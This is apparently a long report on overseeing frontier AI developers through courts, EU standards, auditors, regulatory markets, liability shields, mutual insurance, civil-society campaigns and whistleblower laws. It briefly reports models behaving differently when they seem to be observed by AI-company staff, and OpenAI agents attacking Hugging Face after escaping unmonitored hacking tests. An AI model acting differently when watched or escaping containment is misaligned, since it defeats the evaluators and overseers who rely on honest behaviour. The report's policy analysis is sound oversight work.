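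A federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. As of July 2026, the appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A win for xAI would give developers arguments against other disclosure laws, possibly including SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. Those arguments would have less force against a law requiring confidential reports to the state, because developers would not have to tell the public anything.

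Courts can protect a developer from a regulator that exceeds its powers or acts for political reasons. They can also help people who want stricter oversight, since US federal courts can order an agency to carry out a duty it has unlawfully neglected. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress passes an AI law with a vague phrase such as "catastrophic risk", judges will have the final say on what it means. Congress could leave judges less to decide by defining the term precisely or by expressly authorizing an agency to define it.

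## Standards bodies, auditors and insurers

When a legislature puts a phrase such as "catastrophic risk" into a law, other people still have to specify which tests a developer must run and what counts as passing. Someone also has to check that the developer ran the tests properly, and that person will probably be more careful if a mistake costs them money.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, recounts that US fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Frontier AI has no such arrangement yet. Its standards are incomplete, its auditors mostly work by invitation, and insurers are reluctant to cover the largest risks.

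### How a technical standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. It is not binding on its own. The European Commission can ask the European standards organisations to write one to support a particular law. If the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it has to prove its compliance some other way.

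If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and a standard prescribes a test for it, then for most practical purposes a company that passes the test has met the requirement. This gives the people who write the standard a lot of influence.

Late standards can also hold up a law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, credit and policing. They missed their April 2025 deadline, and that October they agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The legal duties were due to start in August 2026, before the standards would be ready, so the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a delay of 16 months for standalone systems, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until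 August 2028. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of these systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says Brussels has only gained time.

The postponement did not affect the duties on frontier developers, but it shows that a committee can delay a law by working slowly, even if nobody on it means to. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate.

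For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is available. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

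Much of the Code is more concrete than the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment requiring each developer to assign four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. The developer must describe these assignments in its safety framework and give the people who hold these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. After an accident, an investigator could then ask who owned the risk and what they had been told.

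The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty to use them.

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, their best-known AI standard. It describes a management system in which a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and review its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that the company does these things, but the certificate is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

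Other standards are much more specific. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard that requires generative AI models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and at most 5% of those they should answer. This rule is easy to check, but it is also easy to train for, and a model that passes could still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

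In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Neither can order a developer to follow its guidance.

Voluntary standards can gain legal weight indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. A 2025 Texas law can help a company defend itself if it has followed NIST's framework. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often compare it with the rest of the industry, and a published standard is convenient evidence of industry practice.

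Insurers can also turn voluntary standards into something close to law, as they have with building codes, though nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. Private organisations write model building codes, which have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that governments almost always adopt them because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly.

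### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI at the start of 2025. More than half came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth from civil society. Committee work takes many hours over several years. A large company can make it part of somebody's job, but a small charity usually can't. Hadfield and Clark cite an older example of this pattern from American accounting standards, where research found that industry groups sent 60–65% of the responses to draft rules.

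Frontier developers may soon have a standards body of their own. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing one before Dario Amodei's public call in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

It often matters little that industry engineers write technical standards. When a private institute published boiler standards in 1836, there was little need for democratic debate because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, nobody wanted steam boilers to explode on riverboats. They object to leaving AI standards to industry because many of those standards settle questions on which people disagree. One ISO document, for example, offers statistical measures of bias, while courts normally treat discrimination as a legal question that depends on the circumstances. A standard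 for biological-weapons tests would raise a similar problem, since its writers would have to decide how much help for a novice is too much.

The EU has tried to make the process more open by paying groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests to take part in standards work. These groups can argue for changes, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Members of the public can comment on drafts, although useful comments require much the same expertise as writing a draft. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's own watchdog, said the process needs more transparency.

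Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice provide further protection. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had sued the supplier of stone that swelled beneath a Dublin youth centre and cracked the building. The court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for that stone, even though a private body had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), two nonprofits had asked for copies of standards, mainly on toy safety. The court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

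The second ruling matters because standards are often expensive. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI and had to agree not to share them. After these rulings, Europeans have a strong claim to read harmonised standards and judges can interpret them, but companies can still dominate the committees that write them.

### What auditors can see, and who pays them

An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, and an auditor might check whether the company ran that test on the version it released.

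Evaluators and auditors need different kinds of access. An evaluator who uses the public version of a model sees only what customers see. Finding the limits of the model's abilities usually takes a version without safety filters, plenty of computing power, and sometimes the model's written reasoning or its weights. An auditor needs internal test results, incident reports, and people who can explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers the people most important. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

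Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding because it was unfavourable. This offer is generous compared with the six days METR spent at OpenAI.

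Critics worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will come to share their outlook. Chiodo says evaluators will make friends with the staff at Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with the first problem, and letting a neutral third party rule on disputed redactions would help with the second. But the company could still withdraw its invitation, and only a public authority, such as the EU's AI Office, can insist on access.

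An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated, and they gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. An evaluator who charges no fee avoids part of this problem, but may still want to be invited back.

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when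 the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Smoke is far easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model, Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from, and the experiment changed several things at once. Still, the size of the effect is a good reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would do this by having the government assign evaluators.

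Even a well-paid and independent auditor would lack settled methods. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed accounting rules, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. The models can also make testing unreliable. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that models given the same task behaved differently depending on who appeared to be using them, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but while older models sometimes showed in their reasoning that they had identified the user, newer models do not.

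Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both sampling and a way to find new problems in advance, which makes the audit team's range of expertise more important. Chiodo argues that the team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Few organisations outside the developers have such a team.

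### Regulatory markets

Several proposals would create a market for checking developers, in the hope that money and competition would attract the missing expertise. Each needs a way to keep developers from picking whichever checker is easiest to satisfy.

| Proposal | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can lose | Main protection against leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | Its licence | The government tests the checker's results |
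| Opt-in certification | The developer, if it wants protection from lawsuits | Its licence | Losing the licence ends the protection of all its clients |
| Developer-owned insurer | Nobody, since one insurer covers every developer | Its members' money | Members pay for one another's accidents |

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets in 2019. In such a market, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it, and every developer has to hire one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, invent ways to monitor compliance and may penalise violations. They compete on cost and efficiency, but all must meet the government's standard of safety. Hadfield and Clark hope the guaranteed demand would attract investors and engineers to a field that few now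 have a financial reason to enter.

In an example about biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which each frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license testing companies whose tests justified high confidence that attackers could not get meaningful help from a model. The panel would reassess the companies often and make its criteria more precise over time.

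A private regulator that became too lenient would risk losing its licence. How well this threat works depends on how many clients the regulator has. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from each of five developers, and that any developer it fails will move to a rival. Failing one developer costs it $10 million a year, while wrongly passing one costs it $50 million if the government finds out and revokes its licence. Leniency therefore pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 20% (10 ÷ 50). With two clients, the figure would be 50%. A regulator with only one client would lose no more by being caught than by being strict, so the threat would not deter it.

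Frontier AI has few developers, so most private regulators would have few clients. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition could fail in a market this small. They also argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies, but this advantage mostly disappears when there are only a handful of companies.

Results are also harder to measure for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and compare the regulators responsible for them. But a year without a biological attack is almost no evidence of how good anyone's tests are, so the government would have to judge the methods themselves. Weil objects that a government able to do this well would need private regulators much less. That seems too pessimistic, because officials could give each private regulator a model with a known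 hidden weakness and see which of them found it, which takes less expertise than finding unknown weaknesses in every new model. Officials would still need the budget and the will to do this. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the government had badly underfunded its oversight.

### Private certification in exchange for liability protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of regulatory markets. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers, with an audit at least once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to electricity, since a fraud victim cannot sue the company that supplied power to the fraudster's computer.

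A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, and Ball specifically mentions a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company. OpenAI could not have used the protection against a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

Ball proposes a collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing a lenient certifier. If a certifier proved negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it certified would lose protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball would also limit how many of a certifier's staff could come from the industry and bar recent industry employees from its board.

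The collective penalty is clever, but a developer would struggle to judge how strictly a certifier treated its rivals, because it could not see their models or test results. The threat is also weakest where most developers use the same certifier, because revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits and the commission might be reluctant to do that. Spreading developers across certifiers would make revocation more credible, but each certifier would have fewer clients and so less to lose.

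Weil, who earlier proposed punitive damages for near misses, has a different objection, which is that liability encourages every worthwhile precaution, whereas a developer with a legal shield only has to meet the conditions for getting it. Ball suggests milder versions of the shield that would partly address this. It could cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. Certification would then be worth less to developers, so fewer might join.

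Legislators have begun to test these ideas. A California bill, SB 813, would have offered certified developers a liability shield, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut set up a pilot programme that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's version because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

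### An insurer owned by the developers

Weil would rather give the checking to somebody who pays when it goes wrong. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would examine them before setting a price. Suppose an insurer earns $10 million a year from a developer with a $2 billion policy, and that overlooking a weakness raises the yearly chance of a full claim by one percentage point. The oversight would cost the insurer an average of

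0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year,

so it would do better to insist on a repair, even if the developer took its business elsewhere. The private regulator in the earlier example had no such bill to fear.

AI developers would first have to find an insurer, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates, from conversations with insurers, that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage for an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for a typical cyber policy of that size, at 0.05–0.5%. Insurers normally spread their risk over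 many unrelated customers, but a single flaw in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Shipowners have insured one another this way since 1855, and American nuclear operators and large law firms also have mutuals. Each frontier developer would pay a premium based on its activity and risks. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that the mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

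Trout proposes that governments encourage the few leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, by requiring them to carry at least about $2 billion in coverage for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the worst cases, such as attacks on infrastructure. Developers also could not meet the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, which Google and Microsoft might otherwise do. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies share the risk in a joint pool, probably at higher premiums.

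A related proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make all developers share liability for catastrophes that one of them could not pay for. This would give them a reason to form their own mutual insurer.

Nuclear power provides the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint pool, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces rare disasters, such as major leaks from storage tanks, but insurance against frequent small spills sometimes makes companies less careful.

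A mutual insurer covering all developers would prevent them from shopping for the most lenient checker, because they would have no other checker to choose. But the developers would own it. Suppose five of them share all claims equally, up to $2 billion per accident. A precaution costs each developer $30 million a year and reduces its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. If one developer skips the precaution, average claims rise by $20 million a year, or $4 million per member. That developer still comes out $26 million ahead, but the other four each lose $4 million and so have good reason to stop it.

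If all five skip the precaution, each saves $30 million and pays $20 million more in claims, so each is $10 million better off. The average harm to the public rises by $500 million a year, of which the mutual pays only $100 million. A mutual that can stop one developer from taking advantage of the others may still let them all take advantage of the public. In this example, they would choose the precaution only if the mutual covered more than $3 billion per accident, ignoring anything they had to pay from their own funds.

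Trout recognises a version of this danger. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer can keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts tend to judge each company against the others. Trout proposes strict liability as the remedy. Trout also argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. That helps less when the members all want the same thing, so adding directors from outside the industry would be useful.

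A mutual also requires competitors to cooperate, which may raise antitrust concerns. US law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the rule against boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to insure a new rival. The rival might be unable to operate without the insurance the law required.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that encourages companies to reduce their risks. Trout concedes that lawyers provided by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because a written record could help someone sue. Trout also has an interest in the outcome as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that has created its own safety standard, AIUC-1. A lawyer who helped write AIUC-1 described it to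 Fortune (2025) as the one clear standard that companies need.

Governments could learn more about the largest risks before requiring anyone to insure them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but they would come from people who have experience pricing rare disasters and no stake in releasing the next model.

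No insurer could cover the worst cases. If a weakness raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would rise by $100 million a year, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit would expect to pay only $2 million more and could profitably ignore the weakness. Weil accepts that extreme risks need direct public oversight, but argues that many of the same precautions protect against both large and small accidents. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since better containment and monitoring would also help against much worse escapes. But some precautions matter only in a rare disaster, such as preventing a model from helping to design a pathogen, and an insurer would have little financial reason to insist on those.

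## Civil society and insiders who speak out

Campaigners and employees can warn of dangers that no insurer would profit from preventing, but they have to persuade someone else to act. Civil society here means campaign groups, unions, journalists, researchers, developers' own staff and others without formal power who bring matters to those who have it. Such groups also take part in standards committees, campaign against data centres and, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), sue developers.

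One way civil society and insiders influence developers is by finding and publishing facts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Civil society groups and insiders also press officials and courts to use their powers, as the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring did.

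The third is to make the developer lose staff or customers over a decision. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But staff do not always use this power to support oversight. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all its employees backed him, and he returned as chief executive within days.

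### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have given up control and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education.

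Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its mission, but a state attorney general can. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Campaigners therefore had to persuade Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where it operates.

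In April 2025, more than fifty organisations signed the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, which asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to sue OpenAI. They wanted him to halt the company's restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets, and move those assets to a nonprofit with an independent board. The request had a precedent in the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations. Ten former OpenAI employees, supported by three Nobel laureates, also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. One of the former employees, Page Hedley, was mainly worried about who would control the technology.

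On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejected the petitioners' legal claims and said their positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from the company's downfall. In October both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, on about twenty conditions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Hedley and other campaigners.

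| | Before | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

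The most important condition in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

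The campaigners got much less than the petition had asked for, because the assets stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but contrary to the mission. It also warned that the right to extra shares could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

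It is hard to say how much of the improvement the campaign caused. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half. Both inquiries therefore began before the coalition's formal request to Bonta, which *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (San Francisco Foundation, 2025) announced in January 2025. The campaign probably had more effect on the terms than on the decision to investigate. OpenAI wrote in its letter that its board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general.

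A year later, OpenAI had met the condition that was easiest to check, which was to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published that autumn, points out that the other nine directors still sit on both boards. Those nine have to put the mission first when they act for the nonprofit, but also consider investors when they act for the company.

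The conditions did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. The committee oversees safety practices during development as well as release, so the missing monitoring was within its remit. Eight months earlier, however, Not For Private Gain had warned that part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff. Contrary to the report card, the agreement does not require OpenAI to staff the committee properly, which is a significant omission.

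In May 2026, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI tried to reopen the deal. It asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and reconsider its governance, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). Bonta took OpenAI to court that November, but the case concerned the safety of OpenAI's testing (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

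### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Musk's lawsuit also gave OpenAI a way to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suggested the nonprofits had ties to Musk, who owns a competitor. They called the demands overly broad and said the subpoenas looked like intimidation.

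Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a group that had criticised the restructuring and worked on California's SB 53. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinnertime with a subpoena for all his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog group, received a demand for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees.

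According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. Whether a competitor is paying for a campaign is a reasonable question, but a group's funding records would answer it, and its messages to legislators about a safety bill mostly would not. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. There was also public evidence that the state was not acting on Musk's behalf. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that California had declined because it did not see how the case served the public interest.

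Subpoenas can harm a nonprofit even when it hands over very little. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that a judge began to reconsider how much OpenAI could demand after seeing the scope of its requests. By then, every insurer Johnston approached had refused to sell his group legal cover, and at least one had explicitly cited the dispute. A small nonprofit that cannot get this cover may decide that criticising a large developer is too risky.

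### Public safety ratings

Campaigners can also pressure several developers at once by grading them. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The institute's staff gather evidence from published documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for preventing a catastrophe.

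In the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba came last with a D−. No company scored above a D on preventing a catastrophe.

The index clearly shows which companies disclose least, but disclosure only partly measures safety. OpenAI tied for the top grade seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts could read the company's safety framework but could not see whether anyone had turned on the monitoring software for a particular test.

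There is little clear evidence that ratings change what companies do. xAI published a safety framework in August 2025, a month after the index's July edition gave it a D. But xAI had already promised a framework at an international summit in 2024, the Midas Project had publicised its failure to meet its own deadline, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The index may have added to the pressure. The same edition noted that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and attributed this to press coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements.

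### Legal protection for staff who report dangers

Employees can see things that campaigners and raters cannot, but they risk their jobs by revealing them. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. These laws help less in AI, where a dangerous practice may be legal.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

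SB 53's additional protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer on another team had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests, the engineer would have had to rely on older, more general laws for protection. A member of the safety team would have been better protected, particularly if the lack of monitoring broke a promise in OpenAI's safety framework, because breaking such a promise violates SB 53.

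Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online channel for them. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers nationwide, including contractors.

These laws mainly cover reports to officials or managers, and employees who go to the press have much less protection. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Developers have secrets worth protecting, such as model weights and instructions for making weapons. A confidential channel to a competent regulator would let staff report a danger without publishing those secrets, but California's attorney general has no large team of AI specialists to read the reports.

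### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He could therefore say that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

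Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific violation. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would under pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon considered the safety work real but inadequate, and thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. A whistleblower law would be of little use for a complaint like this, though a legislature could do more in response. Fortune (2026) objected, however, that the warning left the public unsure what to do next.

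David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned less than a month later. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Bot Mutiny, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

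Robinson's criticism is more useful to an overseer than Coxon's because it identifies a working practice that an auditor could examine. For instance, an auditor could ask how often OpenAI had delayed a launch to finish a test.

The effect of the resignations is hard to isolate because developers were already under pressure over the summer's break-ins. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment the day after Coxon's post. Dario Amodei published his plan for slower development within the week, and company leaders signed a non-binding pledge with President Trump at the end of the month. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, credits Coxon with starting the wider debate that led up to these events.

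On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. One argument for leaving is that their work and reputation help a company recruit, raise money and reassure regulators while it continues to race. People who leave can also speak more freely and take their skills to regulators or independent evaluators, which are short of experts.

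Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He said Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Someone has to work on that plan, and only the developers have the most advanced models to study. If the most worried people leave, less worried people will probably replace them, and regulators will have fewer insiders who would report a problem. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date within months.

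Whether it is better to leave or stay depends partly on the job. When somebody like Coxon leaves, the company loses help in making its models more capable, but when somebody who monitors dangerous tests leaves, the tests may go ahead with less monitoring. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for employees like Coxon, and for safety staff whose managers repeatedly ignore them. Those who stay would have more influence if they agreed in advance on what would make them resign together, since a company can replace one person much more easily than a whole team.

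### Whom advocacy groups speak for

Nobody elected the groups that campaign on AI, and their views may differ from those of the public they claim to represent. But two elected attorneys general, whom voters can remove, decided what happened to OpenAI, not these groups. The objection is stronger where officials hear only from the best-organised groups. More than fifty Californian nonprofits, unions and foundations are a broad coalition by the standards of AI policy, but they are a small part of "all of humanity". Officials can reduce the problem by publishing whom they meet and inviting comments from people they do not usually hear from.

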